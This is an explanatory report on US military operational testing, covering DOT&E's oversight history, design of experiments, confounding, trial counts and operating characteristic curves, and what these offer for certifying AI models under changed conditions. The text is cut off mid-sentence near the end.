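# Military operational testing and what it offers the certification of AI under changed conditions

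## What operational testing is and how changed conditions affect a test result

Operational testing checks whether a complete military system accomplishes its mission when representative users operate it in realistic conditions. The US armed forces test trucks, aircraft, missiles and software this way, normally before they commit to full production or wide fielding. The US Department of Defense (DoD) set out its current rules in a December 2024 instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*. Testers must use a production model or something equivalent to it. Trained service members operate it against the threats and in the weather and terrain they would expect to meet, including extremes. The manufacturer's employees may take part only as far as they would in a real deployment.

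Developmental testing usually comes before operational testing. Engineers, often working with the developer, check the system and its parts against a technical specification. They might check whether the radar reaches the range in the contract or the engine delivers the stated power. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional order. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, one that passes moves on to operational testing, and one that fails there returns to developmental testing. The division is now less sharp because DoD encourages "integrated" events that collect data for both purposes, though major programmes still need a dedicated operational test before the decision on full production. The dedicated test matters because a system can meet its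 whole specification and still fail its users if the specification omits something important in the field.

### Who runs the tests and who checks them

A programme office, headed by a programme manager, develops and buys the system. The manager budgets for the testing and has to leave time to fix any problems found. Each military department has a service test agency that plans and runs the operational test. Under DoD's rules, the agency reports directly to the chief of its service.

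The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's testing office and sits above the services. By its own account, it chooses which programmes to oversee, approves their test plans, observes the tests, analyses the data independently, and reports to the Pentagon's leadership and the defence committees of Congress. Congress created the office by law and uses its reports in deciding which weapons to pay for.

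Congress did so in 1983 because the people developing weapons also oversaw their testing. The official responsible for operational testing reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was also in charge of development. Asman (1983), in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted a congressional staffer who compared the department to students who "not only grade their own exams, but make them up as well". Asman also complained of easy targets and of performance standards that were lowered after poor results.

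GAO (1983), Congress's auditor and now called the Government Accountability Office, made similar complaints in testimony that June. It reported that the department was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they performed, and blamed shortages of aerial targets and of simulators for enemy electronic warfare. The data sheets sent to Congress left out test results and known weaknesses. Senator Warren's office (2026) reports that the Senate backed the new office 91 to 5. The Pentagon's leadership objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* Under the office's statute, *10 USC 139*, the President appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for removing one.

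The office cannot veto production, although people often say it can. CBS News, for example, wrote in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that no weapon can go into full production without the office's signoff. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), the office is required only to report, before the full-production decision, on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirmed that the system works. After studying 13 weapon programmes, GAO concluded that the office's oversight had made tests more realistic and more thorough, and attributed this to the office's independence. But GAO also warned that the office could not ensure that only systems with proven performance went ahead. The office's authorised civilian posts have since fallen from 89 in May 2025 to 45 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems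 Testing* (2026).

### Effectiveness and suitability

Operational testers judge a system's effectiveness and suitability. Effectiveness is whether the system accomplishes its mission in the hands of the unit that uses it. Suitability is whether it is reliable, maintainable and usable in service, which includes the quality of its manuals and training.

The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armoured truck that partly replaces the Humvee, shows how the two can differ. Army and Marine units tested it in four combat scenarios in California in early 2018, three lasting 96 hours and one lasting 168. In its report for that fiscal year, DOT&E judged three of the four variants effective. Units completed 17 of 24 missions, and most of the failures came from combat losses; only one was caused by the truck itself. DOT&E judged the fourth variant, a missile carrier, not effective because it gave crews less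 ability to engage targets than their existing Humvee and was slow and difficult to reload.

No variant was suitable. The trucks broke down more often than the requirement allowed, mainly because of faults in engine wiring, tires and brakes. Doors also failed to open. Military mechanics could not keep the trucks running without help from the manufacturer's field representatives, partly because the manuals had incorrect instructions and lacked troubleshooting steps.

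Two years later, the same family of trucks had much better results. DOT&E's *Army Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, from the fiscal year 2020 report, says the truck beat its requirement of 2,400 miles between mission-ending failures over 36,000 miles at Army proving grounds. The manufacturer's representatives did the maintenance in that test, at about 0.69 hours per repair, and the truck had still not met its target of half an hour for repairs by military mechanics. The programme had also modified the truck in the meantime, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the gentler setting. But the proving-ground mileage alone reveals little about how an Army unit copes on its own, which was half of the trouble in 2018.

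### How conditions change between test and use

An environmental shift is a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a system and the conditions in which they use it. Some shift is almost unavoidable for machine-learning systems, and the National Academies call it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet operational conditions absent from their training data. How well a test result holds after a shift depends on which conditions changed.

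Sometimes only the mix of familiar conditions changes. Take a classifier, a program that sorts images of vehicles by type, and suppose it is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in snow. Its overall accuracy is the average of those two rates, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs:

overall accuracy = (share of clear images × 95%) + (share of snow images × 50%)

If 90% of the test images are clear and the rest contain snow, the classifier scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. If a unit then uses it somewhere with snow in 70% of the images, its accuracy is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%. The classifier's accuracy in each condition hasn't changed, but its overall accuracy falls by 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of images with snow. A buyer who required 80% accuracy would have accepted it on the test result, but it would fall short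 of that requirement anywhere with snow in more than a third of the images.

This kind of shift is easy to correct for if the testers kept separate scores for clear weather and snow. Anyone with those scores and a weather forecast for a new place can recalculate the overall score. This assumes that snow in the test resembles snow in the field. If the testers had light flurries and the unit gets blizzards, the 50% figure for snow no longer applies, because the unit now faces conditions that the test didn't cover.

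If the testers never tried a condition, they have no score for it to reweight. Suppose the deployment is 30% clear, 50% snow and 20% fog, and the test contained no fog. The clear and snow images contribute 28.5 and 25 points, 53.5 in all. Fog could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so based on the test alone, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 53.5% to 73.5%. Narrowing that range requires either a test in fog or an argument that fog resembles something already tested. If fog was missing only from the training data, the classifier may do badly in it, but the testers will see that. If fog was missing from the test, whether or not it was in the training data, users will be the first to find out how well the classifier handles it.

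Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw a further distinction between two kinds of unfamiliar input, using the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the range of conditions the designers planned for. A rare European sign lies inside that range, but the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn it. For a military system, the corresponding range is the operational envelope, the full range of conditions in which its owners expect to use it. A test can miss parts of this envelope just as training data can.

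Finally, the relation between input and correct answer can change. Suppose the classifier labels vehicles as friendly or hostile, and the enemy captures some friendly trucks and starts driving them. The images look the same, so the classifier gives the same answers as before, but its answers for those trucks are now mostly wrong. If captured trucks make up a tenth of the clear-weather images, and the classifier used to label 95% of them correctly, as it did other vehicles, its clear-weather accuracy drops from 95% to 86%. Reweighting doesn't correct for this, because the clear-weather score is itself out of date. Rerunning the old test wouldn't reveal the drop unless someone noticed that the answer key was wrong, because the classifier would still score 95% against the old key.

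In machine learning notation, *p(x)* is the distribution of inputs and *p(y|x)* is the probability that *y* is the correct answer for input *x*. Hodge and colleagues use the standard term "covariate shift" for cases in which *p(x)* changes and *p(y|x)* stays the same. Their example is a vision model that is trained on daytime images and used at night. The snowier deployment and the fog are both covariate shifts, while the captured trucks are a change in *p(y|x)*. For a tester, the difference between the snow and the fog matters at least as much as this formal distinction, because a tester can recalculate the result for a new mix of tested conditions but needs new trials for a new condition.

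### What it can mean to certify an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In a frontier-model evaluation, people give the model a set of tasks, score its output, and use the scores to estimate what it can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. The model usually runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and changing the scaffold can change the score. Every form of environmental shift also occurs here. Real users send a different mix of requests than the evaluators did, as well as requests that no evaluator thought of, and sometimes the right answer changes, as when a legislature amends the law a user is asking about.

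In the Pentagon, certification is narrower than operational testing. Different authorities certify different properties, such as airworthiness, nuclear safety or interoperability (the ability to exchange data with other systems), and the programme manager must work out which certificates the system needs. Pentagon rules require interoperability certification before a new capability goes into the field and again before any upgrade does.

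A certificate for a system whose performance varies with conditions is only meaningful if it states the conditions and configuration it covers and the uncertainty of the result. Suppose the weather test consisted of 200 images, and the classifier was right on 171 of 180 clear images and 10 of 20 snow images. A defensible certificate would name the software version and the camera, and report both results with their 95% confidence intervals, which are about 91% to 98% for clear images and 27% to 73% for snow. It would make no claim about fog, because the test included no fog images. This certificate would be more useful to a commander heading into snow than one that reported only the overall accuracy of 90.5%.

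Safety engineers already normally limit their claims to particular conditions. Hodge and colleagues write that safety claims apply to a defined operating domain, and that nobody can assume the guarantees still hold once a system leaves it. Military users set such limits too. In 1997, GAO reported that the Pentagon testing office had insisted on tests of mass parachute drops from C-17 transport aircraft flying in close formation. The tests confirmed operational limitations, and the Army had still not approved the manoeuvre at the time of the report.

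The configuration needs the same care. DoD has testers review earlier data whenever later hardware or software changes may have affected them. A frontier model's configuration includes the exact model version, its standing instructions, the scaffold and the safeguards, and a developer can change any of these in an afternoon.

Military testers have decades of experience testing claims of this form. They use design of experiments, a statistical method, to plan which combinations of conditions to test. They also calculate how many trials a claim needs and decide in advance what counts as a pass. Which of these methods can evaluators of frontier models use unchanged, which do they have to adapt, and which rest on assumptions that don't hold for these models?

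## How the conditions of an operational test are chosen

Testers cannot fly a missile in every combination of weather, terrain, target and enemy defence, so they pick a few dozen trials and plan them together as one experiment. In October 2010 Michael Gilmore, then director of the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), told the service test agencies what he looked for when approving such plans. *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE) in Operational Test* (2010) lists a goal, response variables, the factors that affect them, a method for varying those factors, and figures for statistical confidence and power. Gilmore expected operators and engineers to settle the questions and the factors at the start.

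Less than three years later, Gilmore complained that the Navy's test agency was not following the intent of this guidance. In a June 2013 DOT&E memorandum to the agency's commander, *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation*, he objected that most of the agency's test designs only checked whether a system met its written requirement. He wanted to know how performance varied across the whole operational envelope, and checking the requirement was only a smaller part of that.

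### From the mission to a measurement

The goal is what the testers want to learn about the mission. Gilmore's sample wording was that a test would "characterize miss distance under a range of operationally realistic conditions", followed by the factors and the statistical model. Miss distance is the response variable, the quantity testers measure in each trial. Gilmore wanted response variables to reflect the mission, such as whether a ship survives an attack, and not just one subsystem, such as how far the ship's radar reaches.

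He also wanted continuous measurements instead of pass/fail scores. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), a collection of training slides and case studies, suggests recording miss distance instead of hit or miss, and the range at which a submarine detects a mine instead of whether it detects one. Each trial then yields more information, because a pass/fail score treats misses of 3 metres and 300 metres as the same.

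Testers who plan a test around miss distance still need to count hits, because the average miss can mislead. Suppose one missile lands 1 metre from its aim point nine times in ten and 500 metres away the tenth time, while another always lands 10 metres away. The first misses by about 51 metres on average and the second by 10. But if the warhead must land within 5 metres to destroy the target, the first missile succeeds 90% of the time and the second never does.

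### Factors and levels

A factor is a condition that may affect the response, such as altitude. Its levels are the values tested, such as 5,000 and 15,000 feet. Testers can find factors in the written requirement, but Gilmore thought the Navy relied on it too heavily. Crews of the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft, would use its sensors in environments and against threats beyond those in the minimum requirement. The requirements document listed some environments only as an "objective", a level of performance the Navy wanted but did not require, and it did not mention specific threats. Gilmore said the test had to include these environments and threats anyway.

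The draft plan for the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile (ESSM), which ships fire at incoming missiles, had the same weakness. It called for tests against single targets because the requirement covered only those, although the Navy uses ESSM against raids of two or more missiles. A ship's crew could have taken a good test result as evidence about raids, even though none were tested.

Testing a system beyond its requirements leaves fewer trials for the conditions the buyer specified. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) discusses a system that must carry 20 tons. Testing it at 25 tons as well gives the buyer information about heavier loads, but leaves somewhat less evidence about performance at 20. The panel thought this could be worthwhile because people find it hard to predict what they will later need a system to do.

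Planners then decide whether to vary each factor deliberately, hold it constant, or let it change by itself and record its value. According to DOT&E's training slides, the choice depends on how much the factor matters and how often each level occurs in operations. If the factor has a large effect and all its levels are common, testers vary it across all of them. If one level is by far the most common, they fix the factor at that level and only "demonstrate" the others, which means running them too few times for a statistical comparison.

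This rule reduces the number of trials, but it provides the least evidence about the conditions where an environmental shift would do the most harm. If planners expect snow on one day in ten, they may demonstrate the system in snow in two or three runs. A unit that later moves to the Arctic then has only those runs as evidence of how the system performs there.

Testers also take a risk when they only record a factor they could have controlled. Under the draft plan for LHA-6, an amphibious assault ship, testers would vary whether threats came from one direction or several, but only record the angle at which they arrived. The ship's guns are not arranged symmetrically, so some angles may be harder to defend than others. If every threat happened to arrive on the better-defended side, testers would learn this from the records only after the test had ended. Since operators steered the targets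 by remote control, DOT&E told the Navy in a memorandum to set the angle in advance.

Even factors that testers control can vary together. BAE Systems' *Marine aviators complete operational test and evaluation of APKWS* (2012) describes the company's Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS) as a laser-guided 2.75-inch rocket that Marines fire from helicopters. In its testing, Gilmore wrote, crews flew all the low-altitude runs at short range and all the high-altitude runs at long range. The rocket performed differently in the two groups, but nobody could tell whether altitude or range was the main cause, a problem statisticians call confounding. To separate the two effects, the testers needed some low-altitude runs at long range and some high-altitude runs at short range, which Gilmore considered entirely feasible. More runs of the original two kinds would not have helped.

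### Which combinations to run

A full factorial design includes every combination of the chosen levels. Three factors with two levels each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Before choosing a design, planners write down the statistical model they intend to fit to the results, because the model determines which combinations they need. For three factors, it might be:

response = overall mean + three main effects + interactions + random variation

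A main effect is the average change in the response when one factor moves from one level to the other. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

DOT&E's appendices contain an example with 24 runs, three in each of eight conditions. The factors that define the conditions are the target's speed, whether it uses countermeasures, and which of two environments the test takes place in. The response is detection range, given without units, and higher is better.

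| Condition | Slow target | Fast target |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1, countermeasures | 0.7, 1.7, 2.6 (mean 1.7) | 2.1, 2.9, 4.1 (mean 3.0) |
| Environment 1, no countermeasures | 4.9, 6.4, 7.5 (mean 6.3) | 3.2, 3.8, 5.0 (mean 4.0) |
| Environment 2, countermeasures | 4.0, 4.3, 5.7 (mean 4.7) | 6.8, 8.3, 6.0 (mean 7.0) |
| Environment 2, no countermeasures | 8.3, 9.2, 10.8 (mean 9.4) | 6.0, 7.0, 7.5 (mean 6.8) |

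Twelve runs have countermeasures and twelve do not, and both groups contain the same mix of speeds and environments. The mean range is 4.10 with countermeasures and 6.63 without, so countermeasures reduce it by about 2.5. Every run also counts towards the comparisons of speed and environment, because the same 24 runs can be regrouped into 12 with slow targets and 12 with fast ones, or into 12 in each environment. The mean range is 3.25 higher in environment 2, while speed makes a difference of only 0.3. Given the scatter within each condition, the 95% margin of error on each comparison is about ±0.9, so the 0.3 difference could easily be due to chance.

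Speed affects how easily a target is detected, but the direction of the effect depends on countermeasures. Slow targets are easier to detect than fast ones without countermeasures but harder to detect with them, because countermeasures reduce the detection range by 4.7 for slow targets and by only 0.4 for fast ones. These opposite effects nearly cancel in the main effect of speed, and testers find them only because the design includes all four combinations of speed and countermeasures.

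Suppose the testers had instead spent all 24 runs on slow targets with countermeasures in environment 1. With the same scatter, they would know the mean range in that condition to within about 0.4, compared with about 1.3 in the spread-out design. But they would have learned nothing about the effects of speed, countermeasures or environment, so they would not know that the system, which does badly in that condition, does much better in others.

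The margin is only 1.3 for a condition with three runs because the analysis pools the results from all eight conditions to estimate the random scatter, assuming that the scatter is about the same in each. A margin based on the three runs alone would typically be about twice as large, because three results give a poor estimate of the scatter. If the sensor were far more erratic in one environment than in the other, the pooled margin would be too small for the more erratic one.

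Testers normally also run the trials in random order. The training slides describe a crew that takes all its short-range shots first and its long-range shots last. The crew improves with practice, so the weapon appears to work better at long range. A random order spreads the effect of practice over both ranges. Testers often can't randomize the order of locations, because they have to finish at one site before moving to the next. In the 24-run example, the difference of 3.25 between environments might therefore come partly from the crew or from something else that changed between the two visits.

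### What smaller designs give up

Each additional two-level factor doubles the number of combinations in a full factorial. Six factors give 64 combinations, and ten give 1,024. According to DOT&E's *Common Test Designs*, full factorials are practical for about three to five factors. With more factors, testers can use a fractional factorial, a carefully selected subset of those combinations.

The 24-run example shows the price. Suppose the testers can afford only half of the eight conditions and choose these four:

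- countermeasures, slow target, environment 2
- countermeasures, fast target, environment 1
- no countermeasures, slow target, environment 1
- no countermeasures, fast target, environment 2

The selection looks balanced because each level of each factor appears twice, but the means in these conditions give environment 2 an advantage of only 1.1. The other four conditions would have given 5.4, and the full design gives 3.25, halfway between the two.

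The reason is the interaction between speed and countermeasures, not random error, since these figures use the same means as before. In the first half, environment 2 always comes with either countermeasures and a slow target or no countermeasures and a fast target. Across the full design, those two combinations of speed and countermeasures have a mean range 2.15 lower than the other two. The half design subtracts this 2.15 from the environment effect, and the other half adds it. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, explains that every main effect in a half fraction of three factors is confounded with the interaction of the other two. Testers who use this design have to assume that those interactions are small, which would be badly wrong in this example.

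Larger fractions can avoid the problem. With five two-level factors, 16 of the 32 combinations can separate every main effect and every two-factor interaction if higher-order interactions are negligible. DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), a memorandum Gilmore sent to all the test agencies that July, grades designs by their "resolution". Resolution III designs, such as the smaller half fraction described earlier, can confuse main effects with two-factor interactions. Resolution IV designs keep main effects clear of these interactions but can confuse the interactions with one another. Resolution V designs avoid both kinds of confusion. Gilmore thought models with main effects and two-factor interactions usually described major changes in performance well enough, because a few simple effects dominate most systems.

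Optimal designs are useful when factors have unequal numbers of levels or when some combinations are impossible. The planner gives the model and the number of runs to a computer, which searches for the set of conditions that scores best on a mathematical criterion. One common criterion favours precise estimates of the factors' effects, and another favours precise predictions across the envelope. A design that is best by one criterion may be poor by another. The design also depends on the model being right, so DOT&E, in its list of designs, advises testers to add points in case it isn't.

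DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* gives an example of a finished plan for testing a notional precision-guided weapon. For stationary land targets, the plan crosses four kinds of terrain with two target orientations, two levels of contrast and two ranges of sun elevation, making 32 conditions. An aircraft carries the weapon past each target three times without releasing it, while the seeker tracks the target, for a total of 96 runs. The three passes happen on the same flight because repeating a pass is cheaper than repeating a flight. They therefore probably share the same weather and crew and provide less information than three separate flights would.

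Even this official example has confounded factors. The plan records humidity but does not control it, and its run table lists high humidity for every coastal and urban run and low humidity for every mountain and desert run, so nobody could separate the effect of humidity from the difference between those two groups of terrain. Another 30 runs are meant only to demonstrate countermeasures. In the 12 with GPS jamming, one jamming profile is always paired with a high sun and the other with a low sun, so an analyst who compared the two profiles would face the same difficulty as in the APKWS test.

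### Why Gilmore objected to averages

The mean detection range over all 24 runs is 5.4. If the requirement were 5, the system would pass on average but fall short in four of the eight conditions, with a mean of only 1.7 in the worst of them. DOT&E's June memorandum calls an average across all conditions "typically a meaningless analytical result". Gilmore gives the extreme example of a system that never works in one set of conditions and always works in another, so that its average of 50% doesn't describe its performance in either set.

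The average also shifts with the mix of conditions, as it did for the classifier in snow. DOT&E's appendices describe a similar case from the Navy's tests of the mine-detecting sonar on its Virginia-class submarines. After an upgrade to one of the sonar arrays, average detection appeared lower than in the earlier test, but the second minefield contained a different mix of mines. When analysts separated the results by type of mine, they found no significant change in that array's performance.

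A similar problem affects tests that concentrate on difficult cases. AFOTEC (2009), the Air Force's operational test agency, pointed out that when testers pick conditions to find problems, the performance figure depends on which conditions they pick. More trials might uncover more problems, but they wouldn't make the average more accurate. Such a test can still be worth running, as long as nobody treats its failure rate as the rate to expect in service.

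A weighted average of results across scenarios is useful to a buyer choosing between two missiles for a known mix of missions. The National Research Council panel noted that testers could read a required hit rate of 80% as such an average, with scenarios weighted by how often each occurs and how much it matters militarily. The Pentagon already assigns these kinds of weights in its mission profiles, according to the National Academies. But the test report still has to give the result for each scenario, so that the buyer can reweight the results for a different mix. The panel found that evaluations in the 1990s nevertheless focused on means and percentages across environments, and that testers usually had too few trials to make separate results a formal objective.

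### Whether more conditions need more trials

The Navy's testers had a practical reason for keeping the list of factors short. Their manual warned that unnecessary conditions "can exponentially grow the size of the test". Gilmore replied that this was true of full factorials but not of many other designs. Testers could spread the same number of runs over more conditions and use the statistical model to combine the results. He also argued that removing a condition saves little, because its runs help to estimate the random scatter under all the others. If the P-8A programme dropped one environment, he wanted the total number of runs to stay the same.

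Gilmore was right about the main effects of two-level factors. In a balanced design with 24 runs, testers estimate each main effect by comparing 12 runs with the other 12, whether there are three factors or six. But the number of possible two-factor interactions rises from 3 to 15. With six factors, the model has 22 terms to estimate (the mean, 6 main effects and 15 interactions), which leaves almost no information for estimating the random scatter. With seven factors it has 29 terms, more than the number of runs. The testers then have to assume that some interactions are zero, which would have been a serious mistake in the detection-range example.

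Adding conditions without adding runs also works less well when a factor has many levels, because each level gets fewer runs. The precision-guided weapon example includes a second plan, for moving ships, that uses an optimal design. It has five levels of sun elevation, four types of target, four viewing angles and two ranges. These make 160 combinations, and the plan also includes two kinds of enemy defences, but it has only 80 runs. DOT&E calculated that the test has a 99% chance of detecting a large effect of target range but only a 56% chance of detecting an equally large effect of sun elevation. The planners accepted this because earlier tests would add evidence. So the Navy was wrong that every extra condition must enlarge the test, but a test kept to the same size may miss some of the effects it was meant to find.

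Testers usually compromise by screening factors early. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* guidance for test master plans calls for an initial list of factors at the first major programme review, a refined list at the second, and complete test designs by the third. Screening experiments along the way identify which factors matter. They cost less than operational trials but may miss a factor that matters only when real crews operate the complete system.

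### Factors nobody listed and conditions nobody can stage

No test design can measure the effect of a factor that the planners overlooked and that never changed during the test. Running the trials in random order protects comparisons from overlooked factors that do change, such as a crew's growing skill. But it can't reveal that a system fails in winter if all the trials took place in summer.

Some conditions are known but impossible to stage. Gilmore told the Navy to work with his office when it couldn't obtain a particular threat, and said dropping such cases from the evaluation was unacceptable. One solution is simulation. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says testers could not stage realistic scenarios with dense enemy threats for the F-35 fighter in open air, so they used a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment. The Department of Defense's *MS TE Guidebook* (2025) recommends design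 of experiments for checking simulations as well, and explains how to combine their output with data from physical tests.

In July 2013 Gilmore wrote that testers must validate their simulations with live data from the full range of operational conditions. This is hardest for the conditions they simulate because they can't stage them live. They can compare a simulation with flights against a few threats, but they must still assume that it remains accurate for a dense group of threats.

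The same memorandum warns that design of experiments offers no "magical" way to predict performance in untested regions of the envelope. Predictions between tested points are safer when the factor is continuous. After trials at 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 feet, testers can reasonably estimate performance at 12,000 feet. To estimate it at 30,000 feet, they would have to assume that the same pattern continues, which the data can't confirm. A factor such as terrain may have no intermediate values, because results from desert and mountains don't define a scale on which to place jungle.

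Estimates between tested points can also be wrong. The National Research Council panel described a missile whose chance of hitting its target stays near 100% at short distances, drops steeply, and then levels off near zero. Suppose testers measure 95% at 2 kilometres and 5% at 10. A straight line between those points predicts 50% at 6 kilometres, but if the drop comes at 4 kilometres, the true figure at 6 could be close to 5%. A few trials at 6 kilometres would reveal the error.

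## How many trials an operational test needs

The number of trials a test needs depends on what testers want to claim from the results and how often they can accept being wrong. Many testers used to choose it less carefully. *Science of Test* (Lillard and Freeman, 2014) lists some familiar reasons: three trials because that is all the money allows, eight because someone approved eight last time, and 30 because "something good happens at 30". *Determining How Much Testing is Enough* (Medlin, Avery and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 2010 review for DOT&E found testers often relied on intuition and rules of thumb instead of calculating the risk of a wrong decision.

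### Tests that allow no failures

Suppose a buyer wants a missile that hits at least 90% of the time, and the testers will pass it only if every shot hits. If its true hit rate is exactly 90% and the shots are independent, its chance of hitting *n* times in a row is 0.9^*n*. For 10 shots that chance is 35%, so ten hits out of ten would be weak evidence that the missile does better than 90%. For 22 shots the chance is just under 10%.

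In general, the testers choose *n* so that a system at exactly the required success rate *p* would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence they want:

p^n ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(p)

They round the result up to a whole number of trials.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Confidence | Trials, all successful |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
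| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

Quality engineers call this the success run theorem. Jose (2023) gives the first two rows as standard examples, and the documentation for the Python package `reliability` gives the last. At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the buyer will tolerate, so a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials.

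Passing at 90% confidence means that a missile below the requirement would have had at most a 10% chance of passing, not that there is a 90% probability that the missile meets the requirement.

A single failure ends this kind of test, even if the cause is bad luck. To allow one failure and keep the same confidence, testers have to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

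0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) ≤ 0.1

The smallest number of trials that satisfies this is 38, so tolerating one failure costs 16 extra shots.

### The buyer's risk and the developer's risk

An operating characteristic curve plots a system's chance of passing a given test against its true performance. For the 22-trial test, the curve is almost flat at first, and a system that truly succeeds 80% of the time has a 0.7% chance of passing. The chance rises to 10% for a 90% system, 32% for a 95% system and 80% for a 99% system. It reaches 100% only for a system that never fails.

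The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a system that falls short, which here is at most 10%. The developer's risk is the chance that a good system fails the test. A system that succeeds in 95% of trials, with half the failure rate the buyer would tolerate, still has a 68% chance of failing the test. The 38-trial test reduces that to 57%. Testers need about 190 trials, with 13 failures allowed, to bring both risks just under 10%.

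Truett (2013) attributes this imbalance to the usual form of military requirements in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*. The Pentagon normally states one number and presumes that the system falls short until the data show otherwise. At exactly that number, the two risks add up to 100%, so reducing one increases the other. Truett gives the example of a 50-trial test of a 90% requirement. A system with a 95% success rate passes 54% of the time if the testers allow two failures, and 28% of the time if they allow one.

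Truett proposes that the buyer choose two success rates, one that should pass the test and one that should fail. If a 90% system should pass and an 80% system should fail, 86 trials with up to 12 failures allowed keep both the developer's risk (that a 90% system fails) and the buyer's risk (that an 80% system passes) at 10% or less. With only 50 trials, the developer or the buyer has to accept more risk. Allowing up to six failures gives the developer a 23% risk and the buyer a 10% risk, while allowing up to seven changes these to 12% and 19%.

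Developers can also protect themselves by building a system that exceeds the requirement, but they need a large margin when the test has few trials. The National Research Council panel calculated the true reliability a system needs to have about a 79% chance of demonstrating 81% reliability at 80% confidence. That reliability is 97.1% with 8 trials, 88.5% with 50, and 84.1% with 400.

No formula sets the acceptable risks. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* says the office has no default levels and expects each programme to justify its own. The National Research Council panel wanted testers to keep adding trials as long as each reduced the expected losses from wrong decisions by more than it cost. The panel conceded that this is difficult, partly because someone would have to weigh soldiers' lives against the cost of testing.

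### Why Gilmore rejected a single threshold test

Truett points out that an operating characteristic curve applies only to a task repeated under the same conditions. Suppose 20 of the 22 missile shots take place in clear weather and two in snow, and the missile always hits in clear weather but only half the time in snow. It has a 25% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, a unit in the Arctic gets a missile that misses half its shots in snow.

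Testers could run a separate 22-trial test in each condition, but eight conditions would take 176 trials. The Navy did something similar when it tested its SPY-1D ship radar. Testers repeated each set of conditions 10 to 20 times so that each could support its own statistical test, for a total of 2,880 test points (Warner, 2013, *Report on the Test Science Roadmap*). A later analysis found that a designed experiment, with one statistical model for all the results, would have needed about a tenth as many.

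Gilmore wrote his July 2013 DOT&E memorandum because planners in government and industry were sizing tests by a single comparison of the overall mean with a threshold. He objected that this calculation depends on the number of runs but not on the conditions they cover. With the same random scatter, it gives the same result for 24 runs in one condition as for 24 runs spread over eight. The memorandum allowed such a comparison when testers can't vary any factors, or when the buyer must treat a system as failing unless its results are significantly above the threshold. In those cases, Gilmore wanted planners to draw operating characteristic curves for several test sizes.

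For all other tests, he wanted planners to show how precisely they would measure performance across conditions, usually by calculating the power to detect the effect of each factor. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a stated size that exists. Confidence, in this setting, is the chance of finding no effect when there is none. For a two-level factor with *N* runs divided equally between the levels, planners compare the effect they want to detect with its standard error, the typical random error in the estimate:

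effect ÷ standard error = (δ / σ) × √N / 2

Here δ is the size of the effect and σ is the standard deviation of repeated runs in the same condition. The earlier detection-range example had three runs in each of eight conditions, so an effect as large as σ is 2.45 standard errors. At 80% confidence, the testers declare an effect when the observed difference exceeds 1.34 standard errors, which gives them about 86% power. At 95% confidence, the cut-off rises to 2.12 standard errors and power falls to 63%. If the effect is half as large as σ, power at 80% confidence is about 47%.

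The *OT Statistical Test Design and Analysis Handbook* (2020) from OPTEVFOR, the Navy's test agency, gives 80% power at 80% confidence as the usual goal. False alarms are common at that confidence level. The 24-run design can estimate seven effects: three main effects, three two-factor interactions and one three-factor interaction. If none of these effects exists, the chance that at least one appears significant is about 1 − 0.8^7 = 79%. Testers who use 80% confidence to look for weaknesses need to check any they find, but the handbook advises stricter confidence when false alarms would have serious consequences.

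Some testers objected that they couldn't calculate power before a test because they didn't know σ. Gilmore replied that they could estimate it from older systems, simulations and engineering judgement, then revise the estimate as a programme moved through its test phases. The estimate needs to be fairly good, because if the true σ is 50% larger than estimated, the test needs 2.25 times as many runs for the same power.

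### Measuring where the runs are

Gilmore's memorandum also recommends checking the correlation between factors, because overlapping factors waste runs. In the APKWS rocket tests, altitude and range always changed together. Suppose the crews had instead flown 12 low-altitude runs, one of them at long range, and 12 high-altitude runs, one of them at short range. The correlation between altitude and range would have been 0.83. The variance inflation factor, which measures how much this correlation increases the variance of each estimated effect, is

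1 / (1 − 0.83²) ≈ 3.3

The margin of error on each effect would be about 1.8 (√3.3) times as wide as in a balanced design. The 24 runs would separate the two effects about as well as seven balanced runs. The memorandum's rule of thumb is to keep the variance inflation factor, here 3.3, below 5, so a plan could satisfy the rule and still lose more than two-thirds of its information about altitude and range.

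Prediction variance measures how uncertain the model's predictions are at each point in the operational envelope. Take three continuous factors, each tested at a low and a high value, and a model with only main effects. With each factor rescaled to run from −1 to +1, the variance of a prediction is proportional to

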